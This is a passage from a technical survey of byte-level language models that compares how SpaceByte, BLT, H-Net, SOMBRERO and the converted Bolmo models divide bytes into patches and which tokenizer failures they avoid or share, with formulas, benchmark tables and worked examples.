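*SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure these designs share. A small encoder reads every byte and turns it into a row of numbers that also reflects the bytes before it. A boundary rule then groups the bytes into patches. The large model, which holds most of the parameters, runs only once per patch. A small decoder predicts each byte from the large model's latest output and the encoder's rows. Because the decoder receives these rows directly, the letters inside a patch remain available to it.

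The amount of computation depends mainly on the average patch length. At six bytes per patch, the large model runs about 667 times on a 4,000-byte passage, compared with 1,000 times for a subword model whose tokens average four bytes. The encoder and decoder still run on all 4,000 bytes.

While a model is generating text, the boundary rule can use only the bytes written so far. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) calls a rule incremental if its cuts in the first part of a text do not depend on what follows. BPE is not incremental, so "Hello wor" produces tokens that never occur at the start of "Hello world". An incremental rule cuts an unfinished prompt as it would cut the same bytes in a finished text, so it avoids this form of the prompt boundary problem.

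### Cuts at spaces and words

SpaceByte (Slagle, 2024) starts a new patch after any "space-like" byte. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, a byte is space-like if it is not a Latin letter, a digit or a UTF-8 continuation byte, and every patch must contain at least one byte that is not space-like. For example, "See the lowest price" is split into "See ", "the ", "lowest " and "price".

Spaces are useful places to cut because the start of a word is usually the hardest part to predict. In an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, a model is asked "Who composed the Magic Flute?" Predicting the "M" of "Mozart" takes knowledge of music, but the remaining letters are easy to predict after that. A cut after the space makes the large model run just before the hard letter.

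The rule works less well outside the Latin alphabet. The first byte of a Chinese or Cyrillic character is not a Latin letter, a digit or a continuation byte, so the rule treats it as space-like and makes a cut at every character. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, measured an average of 6.0 bytes per patch in English and 8.0 in program code, but only 3.4 in Chinese, which is just over one character. The same definition gives Russian about one patch per letter.

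The Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformer (HAT), from the German company Aleph Alpha, splits text into whole words. It puts a byte-level encoder and decoder around a large model that processes one word at a time. HAT has no learned vocabulary, but users still have to install a separate program to split the text. *Introducing TFree-HAT 7B* presents two models with just under seven billion parameters each, one trained from scratch on English and German and a refined version of it. According to the company, they fit 16% more English text and 40% more German text into each position than Llama 3.1 8B.

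### Entropy patches in the Byte Latent Transformer

Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) finds the hard places with a second, much smaller language model. This entropy model has 100 million parameters and predicts text byte by byte. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and for the byte at position i it is

H(xᵢ) = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Here p(v) is the probability that the entropy model assigns to byte value v given the earlier bytes, and the sum covers all 256 values. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is in bits. It is 0 bits if one value is certain, 1 bit if two values each have probability 1/2, and 8 bits if all 256 are equally likely.

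Pagnoni and colleagues use two rules. One starts a patch wherever the entropy is above a fixed threshold, and the other wherever it rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next. They set each threshold to get the average patch length they want.

The table gives invented entropies for one phrase.

| Text | Entropy of each byte, in bits |
|---|---|
| "See " | 4.1, 2.3, 0.9, 0.7 |
| "the " | 2.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 |
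| "lowest " | 3.6, 2.1, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| "price" | 2.8, 1.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |

The same numbers lead to different patches under different rules.

| Rule | Patches |
|---|---|
| Entropy above 2.0 | "S" + "ee " + "the " + "l" + "owest " + "price" |
| Entropy above 2.5 | "See the " + "lowest " + "price" |
| Rise of more than 1.0 | "See " + "the " + "lowest " + "price" |

With a threshold of 2.0, two consecutive bytes can each start a patch, so "l" stands alone. Similarly, in an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, "George R.R. Martin" becomes "G" and one long patch for the rest of the name. The rule based on rises in entropy happens to give the same patches here as SpaceByte. A missing letter changes nearby entropies but should leave most later boundaries in place, whereas in MegaByte it shifts all of them.

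BLT models with one to eight billion parameters predicted text at least as well as subword models trained with the same amount of computation. Pagnoni and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models on the same data, one with Llama 3's tokenizer and one with entropy patches of about 4.5 bytes. BLT averaged 61.1% on seven standard tests, compared with 60.0% for the subword model. For these tests, the researchers lowered BLT's entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which improved its scores but made the large model run more often. Some of BLT's small lead may come from this extra computation.

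Longer patches reduce the compute needed per byte, which leaves room for a bigger model. With eight-byte patches, BLT could have 1.6 to 1.7 times as many parameters as a model with Llama 2's tokenizer and use the same compute at inference. The subword models were better after short training, but BLT overtook them when the training text reached about 2.5 to 3 times the optimal amount for a subword model with that inference compute.

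The advantage was larger on noisy text and spelling. The table gives percentage scores for the eight-billion-parameter models, including Llama 3.1, which had 16 times as much training data.

| Test | Subword, same data | Llama 3.1 | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a text), clean | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag, noisy | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| CUTE, average | 27.5 | 20.0 | 54.1 |
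| CUTE, spelling a word | 1.1 | – | 99.9 |
| CUTE, swapping letters | 2.6 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| CUTE, deleting a word | 75.5 | 84.5 | 56.1 |

The CUTE averages probably exaggerate the difference between BLT and the subword models. Both subword models scored 0% when asked whether a word contains a certain letter, a yes-or-no question they should get right about half the time by guessing. They may have failed to answer in the expected form, and Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might help them. BLT scored 55.9% on that question, which is close to chance. It also got only 11.5% of letter swaps right, so access to the letters was not enough for it to learn to edit them. The byte-level models that scored above 99% on CUTE had trained on similar tasks.

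BLT also did better than the subword model at translating from languages with little training data. Across 27 languages, its translations into English scored 14.0 on average for overlap with a reference translation, compared with 12.1 for the subword model. For Bengali, BLT scored 12.7 and the subword model 4.7. The difference was smaller for translation from English, where BLT averaged 6.4 and the subword model 5.9.

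### Learned boundaries in H-Net

BLT sets its group boundaries with a separately trained entropy model, so training the main model doesn't improve them. H-Net, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Cartesia, learns its boundaries jointly with the rest of the model.

The rule compares neighbouring bytes. For each byte t, the encoder produces a row of numbers xₜ. The model multiplies it by two learned tables to get two new rows, qₜ = W_q xₜ and kₜ = W_k xₜ. The boundary score is

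pₜ = ½ (1 − (qₜ · kₜ₋₁) / (‖qₜ‖ ‖kₜ₋₁‖)),

and a patch starts at byte t if pₜ is at least 0.5. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If qₜ is (1, 0) and kₜ₋₁ is (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6 and the score is 0.2, so there is no cut. If kₜ₋₁ is (−0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.8 and a new patch begins. Hwang and colleagues expect neighbouring rows to differ most where the meaning changes, for example between words.

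Training such a rule is difficult because a cut is all or nothing. Training works by small adjustments, and a small change in a score usually leaves every cut where it was. H-Net gets around this by blending the large model's outputs. If zₜ is the output for a patch and Pₜ is the score at its boundary, the decoder receives

z̄ₜ = Pₜ zₜ + (1 − Pₜ) z̄ₜ₋₁.

A score of 1 passes on the new patch's output alone, and a score of 0.5 mixes it equally with the blended output for the previous patch. Changing a score now changes the predictions gradually, so training can adjust the scores according to whether a cut helps. When Hwang and colleagues removed this blending, the average patch length fluctuated widely during training and predictions got worse.

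H-Net also needs a reason not to cut at every byte, which would give the best detail at the highest cost. The developers choose a target length of N bytes per patch and add a penalty to the training objective,

penalty = N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)],

where F is the share of bytes that start a patch and G is the average boundary score. For a target of six, the penalty is 1 when F and G are both 1/6, rises to 6 if every byte starts a patch, and is about 1.2 if almost none does. Hwang and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.03, and the patches came out at 4.7 to 4.8 bytes instead of six. GPT-2's tokens average 4.6 bytes on the same text.

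The large model can itself be another H-Net, which groups patches into bigger patches. The table shows results for models that all used the same data and roughly as much computation as a subword model with 1.3 billion parameters needs. Accuracy is an average over seven English tests, and the last column gives HellaSwag accuracy with five kinds of noise.

| Model | Cuts | Bits per byte | Accuracy | Noisy HellaSwag |
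|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword Transformer | GPT-2 tokens | 0.730 | 55.5% | 32.3% |
| H-Net with fixed cuts | SpaceByte's rule | 0.726 | 57.1% | 39.8% |
| H-Net, one stage | Learned | 0.728 | 56.2% | 38.6% |
| H-Net, two stages | Learned twice | 0.715 | 58.2% | 40.9% |

In English, learning one level of boundaries was no better than cutting at spaces, but adding a second level helped. The noise results suggest that the robustness comes from reading bytes, since the model with fixed cuts was nearly as robust as the best one. But all these models scored only about 31% when the noise was capitals with spaces between them, where guessing would give 25%.

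Learned cuts mattered more in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. The two-stage H-Net reached 0.703 bits per byte, compared with 0.740 for a subword model and 0.748 for the H-Net with SpaceByte's rule. On program code, learned and fixed cuts were practically equal, at 0.316, and both did better than the subword model, at 0.338.

### Measuring where the cuts fall

Hwang and colleagues mostly inspected their model's boundaries by eye. Without being programmed to, the one-stage H-Net usually cut at spaces, much like SpaceByte. The two-stage model's first level also cut at the first few letters of a word, and its second level often kept several words together, as in "such as" and "the backbone". When the researchers deleted the spaces, H-Net often still cut between the words.

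Neitemeier and colleagues introduced a measure of whether cuts fall where predictions are hard. Surprisal is the model's prediction error on a single byte. Their boundary enrichment score is

B = (average surprisal of the byte after each patch start) / (average surprisal of all bytes).

A score of 1 means the cuts have no relation to difficulty. The score uses the second byte of each patch because H-Net runs its large model as soon as it has read the first, so the second is the earliest byte the new output can help predict. BLT runs its large model when a patch is complete. An H-Net patch that starts at a space therefore has the same effect as a BLT patch that starts at the following letter.

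If the invented entropies for "See the lowest price" also serve as each byte's surprisal, the average over all bytes after the first is 1.11 bits. With H-Net cuts at the three spaces, the next bytes are "t", "l" and "p", which average 2.87 bits, so the score B is about 2.6. If the cuts come one byte later, at the first letter of each word, the next bytes are "h", "o" and "r", which average 1.37 bits, so B is about 1.2.

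Something similar happened when Neitemeier and colleagues trained an H-Net with about one billion parameters on English, German, mathematics and code. It tended to cut at the first letter of a word and scored 1.19. Their variant, SOMBRERO, adds a small term to the training objective that raises boundary scores where the next byte is hard to predict. It also blends outputs byte by byte instead of patch by patch. SOMBRERO tended to cut at spaces, scored 3.04 and reduced prediction error from 0.670 to 0.657 bits per byte. Most of the improvement came from the new blending, which alone lowered the error to 0.657.

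The advantage disappeared in models with 2.2 billion parameters. H-Net's enrichment score rose to 2.0 and SOMBRERO's to 3.1, but the two models had nearly the same prediction error, 0.6126 and 0.6128. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that where the large model runs matters less when the encoder and decoder are bigger.

### When a cut falls badly

A badly placed patch boundary does less damage than a badly placed token boundary. It does not hide any letters, and it cannot produce an under-trained token, because the encoder computes each patch's representation from its bytes instead of looking it up in a table. It mainly affects when the large model runs. If there is no boundary before a hard-to-predict byte, the small decoder has to predict that byte using an outdated output from the large model, while a boundary before an easy byte largely wastes a run of the large model.

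A cut inside a word can also give the decoder misleading information. Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a weak boundary before "du" in "product". Without blending, the letters after the cut depend only on the output for the fragment, which may not match their context. Because the boundary's score is low, blending mixes in the output for the text before it.

In a multiple-choice test, much of the format repeats from question to question, so BLT's entropy model becomes more certain and the patches get longer. Pagnoni and colleagues call this entropy drift. The large model then runs less often, even if the answer is hard. To reduce it in their eight-billion-parameter model, they restarted the entropy model's context at every new line and used the rule based on rises in entropy.

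Different designs can also misplace cuts in the same way. Neitemeier and colleagues gave H-Net and SOMBRERO a string in which numbers followed no pattern but each number determined the letter after it. Both ran their large model before the numbers, where it could not help, instead of before the letters. The two also cut a string of random characters in very similar places, although they differed on ordinary text. These are single examples, but they suggest that designs that differ on ordinary text may still behave alike on unusual input.

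Another common difficulty is that the first byte of a UTF-8 character may not show whether a new written character is starting. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a vowel sign attaches to the letter before it, while a new letter starts a new written character. The vowel sign "ि" and the letter "म" each take three bytes and begin with the same one, 224. A rule like H-Net's scores the boundary using only the earlier text and that first byte, so after identical text it must give both the same score. Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, trained small boundary predictors to separate written characters in 17 languages with scripts of this type. Their error, the average of the missed-boundary and false-cut rates, was 8.76% with UTF-8 and 0.06% with an encoding that puts the more informative byte first.

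BLT and H-Net do not aim to put a boundary between every pair of written characters, and Kim measured boundaries, not wrong answers. The result still matters for the premise that nothing as varied replaces tokenizer vocabularies. All developers who use UTF-8 and a rule of this kind face the same ambiguity in the same scripts, so any errors it causes would tend to be shared across their models.

### Whether different models cut in different places

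The designs leave different amounts of room for disagreement between developers.

| Design | What determines the cuts | When two developers' models cut alike |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceByte | A fixed rule about byte values | Always |
| HAT | A word-splitting program | If both use the same program |
| BLT | An entropy model and a threshold | If they share both |
| H-Net and SOMBRERO | The training run and a target length | If training leads to similar boundaries |

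In BLT, a small difference in entropy near the threshold can change where a patch begins. In an invented example, the "o" in "lowest" has an entropy of 2.1 bits, just above the threshold of 2.0. If another developer's entropy model gave it 1.9, "l" and "owest " would become one patch. Developers would normally train their entropy models on their own data, as Meta did, and a model trained on more German or more code would assign low entropy to different bytes. Developers can also choose different thresholds and change them after training.

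But an entropy model is also easy to share. Pagnoni and colleagues found little benefit from making it larger than 50 million parameters, so a developer might reuse an existing one rather than build a new one, as many now do with tokenizers. If several companies used the same entropy model with the same threshold and context settings, their language models would divide every text at the same points, even if they differed in other ways.

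Learned boundaries are harder to copy without copying the whole model. The best hint that they vary between models comes from the two H-Nets described above. The 2025 model usually cut at spaces, and the later one usually cut at the first letters of words. The comparison is not controlled, because the later model also had a deeper encoder and decoder, different training data, a shorter target length and a much heavier penalty for missing it. Any of these differences could have moved the cuts.

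Researchers have also set different target patch lengths. Hwang and colleagues aimed for six bytes, and Neitemeier and colleagues for 5.0 or 4.6 in their main experiments. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) started at 5.0 and raised the target to about 6.5 during training. In *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models*, Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues (2026) applied a penalty only when the average fell outside a range of about 3.0 to 3.8 bytes. A model with three-byte patches has to split many English words that a model with six-byte patches can keep whole.

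Developers seeking the best performance may still choose different boundaries. The larger H-Net and SOMBRERO predicted text equally well but had clearly different enrichment scores. In English, though, several designs end up cutting at spaces because they are convenient boundaries. H-Net and SOMBRERO learned to do this in training, and even a plain byte-level Transformer developed word-like positions. Models are therefore more likely to differ in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, or inside long words and numbers.

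None of these papers appears to compare the boundaries of two full models that differ only in their random seed, or to check whether models with different boundaries get different questions wrong. The first comparison would be simple. For two models that read the same text,

overlap = (cuts that both models make) / (cuts that at least one of them makes).

In the example phrase, a threshold of 2.0 gives five cuts after the start and the rule based on rises gives three, all among those five, so the overlap is 60%. Two models that each cut at random before one byte in five would overlap by about 11%. But a high overlap in English might only mean that both models cut at spaces, so researchers would need to count cuts at spaces separately.

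With BLT, researchers could test how patch boundaries affect errors without retraining the main model. Because the entropy model is separate, they could replace it with one trained on other data, adjust the threshold to keep the same average patch length, and count how many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This would slightly exaggerate the effect, since the main model never trained with the new boundaries. If few answers changed despite this exaggeration, different boundaries would be a poor replacement for the variety that vocabularies provide.

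## Turning existing models into byte-level models

Most of the byte-level models described so far were trained from scratch, so they could not build on the work already put into the best subword models. Converting a finished subword model (the "parent") into a byte-level model keeps much of that work. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) call this byteification in *Bolmo*. They converted two models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), turning Olmo 3 7B into Bolmo 7B and OLMo 2 1B into Bolmo 1B. The paper came out in December 2025, and *Nature* has since published it, according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

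### Bolmo's parts

Like BLT and H-Net, Bolmo has a small encoder and decoder around a large model that runs once per patch. The large model, called the core, is the parent's Transformer.

| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Give each byte a row of numbers | New rows for bytes, plus the parent's rows for tokens |
| Encoder | Adds information from earlier bytes | New |
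| Boundary predictor | Divides the prompt into patches | New, but learns to copy the parent's tokenizer |
| Core | Processes one patch at a time | The parent |
| Decoder | Predicts the next byte and whether the patch ends there | New |

The embedding of byte i is a sum,

eᵢ = T_byte(xᵢ) + T_subword(x₁, …, xᵢ).

The first term is the byte's own row, and the second is the parent's row for the longest vocabulary entry that ends at that byte. With the toy vocabulary containing "low" and "est", a model reading "lowest" would add the rows for "l", "lo", "low", "e", "es" and "est" in turn. Minixhofer and colleagues say that Bolmo could do without the parent's rows if it had a larger encoder, but looking up a row takes less computation.

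Bolmo decides whether a patch ends after a byte by comparing that byte with the next one, a small change to H-Net's boundary score. The next byte is needed because, in an example from the paper, "flowerbed" should have a cut after "flower" and "flowers" should not, but the two words are identical up to the "r". Since the predictor uses only one byte of lookahead, the patch boundaries in an unfinished prompt can differ from those for the same bytes in a finished text only in whether there is a cut after the prompt's last byte.

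Bolmo has no access to the next byte when it generates text, so it chooses patch boundaries as it writes. Its output alphabet has 512 symbols, with two for each byte value, one for the byte alone and one for the byte followed by a patch boundary.

### The two training stages

In the first stage, the core stays fixed while the new parts learn to reproduce the parent's behaviour on 9.8 billion tokens of text, or about 43 billion bytes. The boundary predictor learns to split text where the parent's tokenizer does. The encoder learns to give the core an input that works like the parent's embedding of the same token. The training procedure compares the two by running both through the first four layers of the core.

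The decoder learns to give each patch the same probability that the parent gives the corresponding token. Suppose the parent gives "low" a probability of 0.2. The decoder could match this with 0.5 for "l", 0.8 for "o" and 0.5 for "w" followed by a boundary, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Without the boundary, the product would also include the probability of longer tokens that start with "low", such as "lower".

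In the second stage, the whole model trains on 39.3 billion tokens, or about 173 billion bytes. It learns to predict the next byte of real text instead of matching the parent's probabilities, although the boundary predictor still copies the parent's tokenizer. The core's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, peaks at about half that of the encoder and decoder.

Minixhofer and colleagues say the 39.3 billion tokens are less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The first stage brings the total to 49.1 billion, but it needs less computation per token because most of the model does not change. Skipping this stage and training the whole model together gave slightly worse predictions, though the difference shrank as training continued.

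### Results against Olmo 3 and BLT

The table gives average scores in percent. For the second column, Minixhofer and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the second-stage data without converting it.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 7B, trained further | Bolmo 7B | BLT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| EXECUTE (similar tasks in several languages) | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 | 46.3 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 31.6 |
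| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 56.6 |
| Other question answering | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 | 68.4 |

Bolmo scores 21.7 points higher than Olmo 3 on CUTE, but further training alone raised Olmo 3's score by 16 points. About three quarters of the improvement therefore seems to come from the training data, which included 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises on words that were not in the test. Minixhofer and colleagues observed that byte-level models did not learn these skills from such short training without the exercises.

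Most of the loss in mathematics also comes from the further training, not from the switch to bytes. Similarly, Bolmo's lead over BLT is weak evidence about byte-level designs. Bolmo beats BLT by 16.5 points on the science questions, but Olmo 3 already beat BLT by 17.3.

Bolmo solved fewer of the programming problems in HumanEval than its parent, Olmo 3, when given one attempt at each (40.6% compared with 49.0%), but more when given 16 (74.7% compared with 71.1%). Bolmo's attempts therefore seem to vary more, although Minixhofer and colleagues caution that other settings for generating text might change this. More varied answers from one model don't mean that its errors differ from those of other models.

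### A recipe for Llama, Qwen and OLMo

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) used a different procedure to convert Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 2 1B in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*. Their models are based on H-Net. They use the parent model's Transformer as the core and a boundary rule that, like Bolmo's, looks one byte ahead.

The first stage has three steps of 10 billion bytes each. The encoder first learns to reproduce the parent's token embeddings. The encoder and core then learn to match the parent's predictions, and finally the boundary rule learns to copy the parent's tokenizer. After this stage, the model reads bytes but still writes tokens. In the second stage, a new decoder replaces the token output and the model trains on another 95 billion bytes, bringing the total across both stages to 125 billion.

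OLMo 2 1B did better when Bao and colleagues trained it step by step than when they trained it on all three goals together, averaging 60.3% rather than 53.0% on seven tests.

After both stages, average accuracy on eight standard tests had fallen by 2.9 points for Llama and 2.2 points for Qwen. These averages exclude GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems on which Qwen fell from 84.2% to 53.5%. Bolmo 7B lost only about five points on the same test, so a loss this large is not inevitable. For OLMo 2 1B, the only parent in both papers, the recipe produced a model that averaged 58.1% on the seven tests. The parent scored 61.9% and Bolmo 1B scored 60.4%, though Bolmo 1B had trained on about 216 billion bytes.

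### What a converted model inherits

A converted model starts with everything its parent's core has learned. In the words of Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025), "the global model remains Olmo 3". An experiment by Minixhofer and colleagues suggests that this is still largely true after the second stage. They took a version of Olmo 3 with extra training in following instructions and added the resulting changes to Bolmo's core:

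new core = Bolmo core + (instruction-trained Olmo 3 core − original Olmo 3 core).

Applying the changes from Olmo 3's instruction training to Bolmo raised its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 31.1% to 67.4% with no further training. The instruction-trained Olmo 3, Bolmo's parent, scored 66.9%. The changes would probably not have helped if Bolmo's core worked very differently from its parent's. Harmful changes to a parent might also carry over. The method depends on the parent's extra training leaving the core compatible with its old embeddings, which is not true of every model.

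At first, the converted model also depends on its parent's token boundaries. After the first stage, Minixhofer and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model with a boundary predictor that could not look ahead. The predictor was wrong at 4% of bytes, and the model averaged 42.5% on nine tests. With the tokenizer's real boundaries, the same model averaged 58.0%, close to the parent's 59.3%.

The second stage lets the core adapt to other boundaries, and developers can use it to make patches longer. Minixhofer and colleagues lengthened patches by joining the parent's tokens, so the remaining target boundaries were still places where the parent's tokenizer cuts. Models from parents with different vocabularies may therefore still divide text differently. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026) proposes that developers could change a byte-level model's boundaries almost independently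 of its predictions, which could remove this difference.

The results from Bao and colleagues give some idea of which differences between parent models survive conversion. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on HellaSwag.

| Test | Qwen, parent | Llama, parent | Qwen, converted | Llama, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.0 | 56.0 | 68.5 | 51.8 |
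| HellaSwag, clean | 73.6 | 73.8 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 59.9 | 46.6 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Random capitals | 59.3 | 53.8 | 48.9 | 49.6 |
| Average of five kinds of noise | 58.2 | 54.1 | 48.9 | 50.6 |

Qwen's lead on MMLU is about 17 points both before and after conversion, so conversion preserved almost all of the difference in knowledge. Its 13-point lead on capitals with spaces between them disappeared.

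Bao and colleagues found that their boundary rule relied heavily on spaces and cut just before each one, so when text has a space between every letter, each letter gets its own patch. This cannot fully explain why Qwen lost its lead, because it still led by about eight points after the first stage, when the rule was already in place. The rest of the lead vanished when the whole models were trained on bytes. Both models trained on the same collection of web text in that stage, which may also have made them more alike.

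Nobody seems to have measured whether the two models now fail on the same questions, but both may be wrong on the same question more often simply because each got worse on noisy text. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 19% of the noisy questions before conversion and 25% after.

These losses are a reason not to assume that converted models are as robust as other byte-level models. They are also consistent with Bolmo 1B's poor TokSuite result on noisy English. But a converted model may be easier to improve. When Bao and colleagues trained Llama and its first-stage conversion on noisy HellaSwag questions, accuracy on spaced capitals stayed at 46.6% for Llama but rose from 48.8% to 56.1% for the conversion.

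### Under-trained tokens after conversion

Bolmo keeps its parent model's embedding rows, including those of any under-trained tokens. A converted model might therefore fail on the same strings as its parent, but neither Minixhofer and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues report testing this.

Land and Bartolo describe a partial precedent in a passage reprinted in HackerNoon's *Secret Tokens, Secret Trouble*. A "medium" model from the French company Mistral may derive from Llama 2 70B, and it could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. Further training had apparently not fixed this, but if the model also kept Llama 2's tokenizer, it still received each of these strings as a single token.

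Bolmo's encoder receives the under-trained row along with the row for every byte and the rows for other vocabulary entries that end earlier in the string. If the under-trained row is close to zero, as some are, adding it changes very little.

Conversion might repair some embedding rows, such as the one for "TheNitrome", a leftover fragment in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes the full username "TheNitromeFan" as one token, so the model does not use the fragment's row. A model converted from GPT-2 by Bolmo's method would look up that row at the second "e" in the username, so training could improve the row.

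However, the first training stage teaches the encoder to imitate the parent's embeddings, including the bad ones. This could pass defects on even to the models by Bao and colleagues, which do not keep the parent's input rows. The effect may be small, since under-trained tokens rarely appear in the training text.

Researchers could test whether a converted model keeps its parent's failures by asking both models to repeat the parent's known under-trained tokens. If failures remain, comparing converted versions with and without the rows retained from the parent would show whether those rows cause them.

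### Many models from a few parents

If each large developer converted its own model, the byte-level models would be built from models as varied as today's. They might lose the failures specific to their old vocabularies but keep the differences that come from their original training data.

The outcome could differ if many developers converted the same few open models. Both research groups started from OLMo models. According to the newsletter *Self-Improvement*, the team behind Bolmo has also converted Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, which it calls "Bwen" and "Blama", so the two groups have drawn on the same three model families.

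If twelve companies each released a converted model, with four based on each of three parents, 18 of the 66 possible pairs (27%) would share a parent, so their cores would have started from the same parameters. These pairs would probably give the same wrong answers more often than pairs with different parents, because both models would start with the same gaps in knowledge.

Conversion causes this loss of diversity mainly when its low cost leads a company to give up training its own model, which removes an independent source of errors. If the company would have adapted Llama anyway, converting it to bytes first adds little new overlap.

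## Which failures disappear, which remain and which become common

Bolmo keeps the embedding rows of the subword model it was converted from and learns to copy that model's token boundaries, so a vocabulary can still influence a model that reads bytes. Whether a vocabulary failure disappears therefore depends partly on whether the model was trained on bytes from the start or converted from a subword model.

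### The four vocabulary failures

A model trained on single bytes from the start cannot have under-trained word pieces, because its embedding table has no rows for word pieces. It receives "SolidGoldMagikarp" as 17 bytes, all of them common in its training text. The model may have learned nothing about the name, but no defective embedding stops it from copying the string. This is inferred from the design, as no published study appears to have searched a byte-level model for strings it cannot repeat, the way Land and Bartolo did with subword models.

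Rare characters could still cause something similar. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a small subword model with byte fallback, which spells out any character missing from the vocabulary as separate bytes. The training data contained only one four-byte character, an emoji of two hearts. When the researchers gave the model only the first byte of other four-byte characters, it completed the emoji in all 43 trials. But those characters all start with the same byte, so every prompt was identical and the 43 trials amount to one observation.

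The prompt boundary problem also disappears by design in models that process single bytes, because they have no tokens for a prompt to split. Incremental patching rules, such as BLT's, also avoid it, and Bolmo's rule nearly does. HKUNLP's demonstration with one Python function is too small to add much evidence.

Byte-level models have direct access to spelling only where letters have their own bytes, as in English. Korean combines two or more letters into a block, which Unicode usually stores as one character. The blocks 가 ("ga") and 나 ("na") contain the same vowel, but UTF-8 stores them as 234, 176, 128 and 235, 130, 152, with no byte in common. Any model that reads UTF-8 has to learn from examples that they share a vowel. The CUTE results suggest that even in English, models need practice at editing as well as access to the letters.

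For fragmentation, a byte-level design guarantees only that a typo changes few of the bytes a model receives. TokSuite's byte-level model handled Turkish typos better than the average model but English typos slightly worse. Models that group bytes can still divide a word differently after a small change to it.

Converted models are especially likely to do so. Kim examined Bwen-8B, a conversion of Qwen3 8B by Bolmo's method, in 18 languages whose characters Qwen's tokenizer often splits. Bwen kept at least 97% of its parent's cuts in each language. Kim also made two edits to each of 3,400 sentences, each replacing a single letter or vowel sign with another of the same length in bytes. For 52.5% of the sentences, at least one edit changed the number of patches.

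In a smaller test with 850 sentences, the number of patches changed for 328 sentences in Bolmo 1B and 326 in Bolmo 7B. For 842 sentences, the number either changed in both models or stayed the same in both, compared with about 448 expected if their responses were unrelated. The models have different parent models but share a tokenizer and a conversion recipe, so Kim cannot tell which of these shared features causes the match. A changed patch count does not necessarily mean a wrong answer, because the decoder still receives every byte.

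### Failures with other causes

A fact missing from the training text stays missing however the text reaches the model, and so does the correction to a misconception that the text repeats. Schaeffer and Koyejo provide indirect evidence that tokenizers have limited influence on which answers models choose. For a multiple-choice question, they split the prediction error on the correct answer into two parts,

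bits = −log₂ P(any option) − log₂ P(correct option | any option).

The first part of the prediction error depends on the total probability the model gives to the listed options, and the second depends on the correct option's share of that total. Suppose a model gives the four options a total probability of 20%, half of it on the correct one. Its error is 2.3 + 1.0 = 3.3 bits. If another model gives them 40%, again with half on the correct one, its error is 1.3 + 1.0 = 2.3 bits. The second model has the lower error, but both favour the correct option equally strongly.

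Across 49 models from TokSuite and *TokEval*, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first part, which has no effect on accuracy. This is an average, so two models could still give different answers to particular questions. The result suggests that removing vocabularies would not close most gaps in knowledge.

Unusual Unicode styling also remains a problem. In TokSuite, it hurt the byte-level model as much as the average model. Mielke and colleagues explain that byte-level models rely on consistent byte sequences, so variants that look alike on screen can cause errors. Such variation can be innocent. For example, Pashto has no digital spelling standard, and its speakers use different byte sequences that look similar. Models that read images of text could avoid this problem. Developers can also convert some styled characters before the text reaches the model, as XGLM's tokenizer does.

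### Bytes as a standard tokenization

Mielke and colleagues argue that it is more useful to see bytes as a "fixed, predefined, and standardized tokenization scheme" than to call byte-level models tokenizer-free, as supporters often do. They add that the only linguistic goal of Unicode's designers was to represent a huge variety of text, so there is no reason to expect this to be the best scheme for a language model.

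Two byte-level models that use UTF-8 receive identical sequences for every text, so any difficulty in a sequence affects both. Their errors may still differ because their training differs, but the errors are more likely to concentrate on the same scripts and characters.

Byte-level models trained on valid text all have under-trained embedding rows for the same 13 byte values, which is the least harmful defect they share. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) reports that these values, 192, 193 and 245 to 255, never occur in valid UTF-8, so the models never receive them in training. The first two could only begin a needlessly long encoding of a one-byte character, and the others lie beyond what Unicode needs. A user cannot trigger them by typing, because no character's encoding contains them. They matter only if a program passes damaged text or another kind of file to the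 model.

### Invalid and wrong characters

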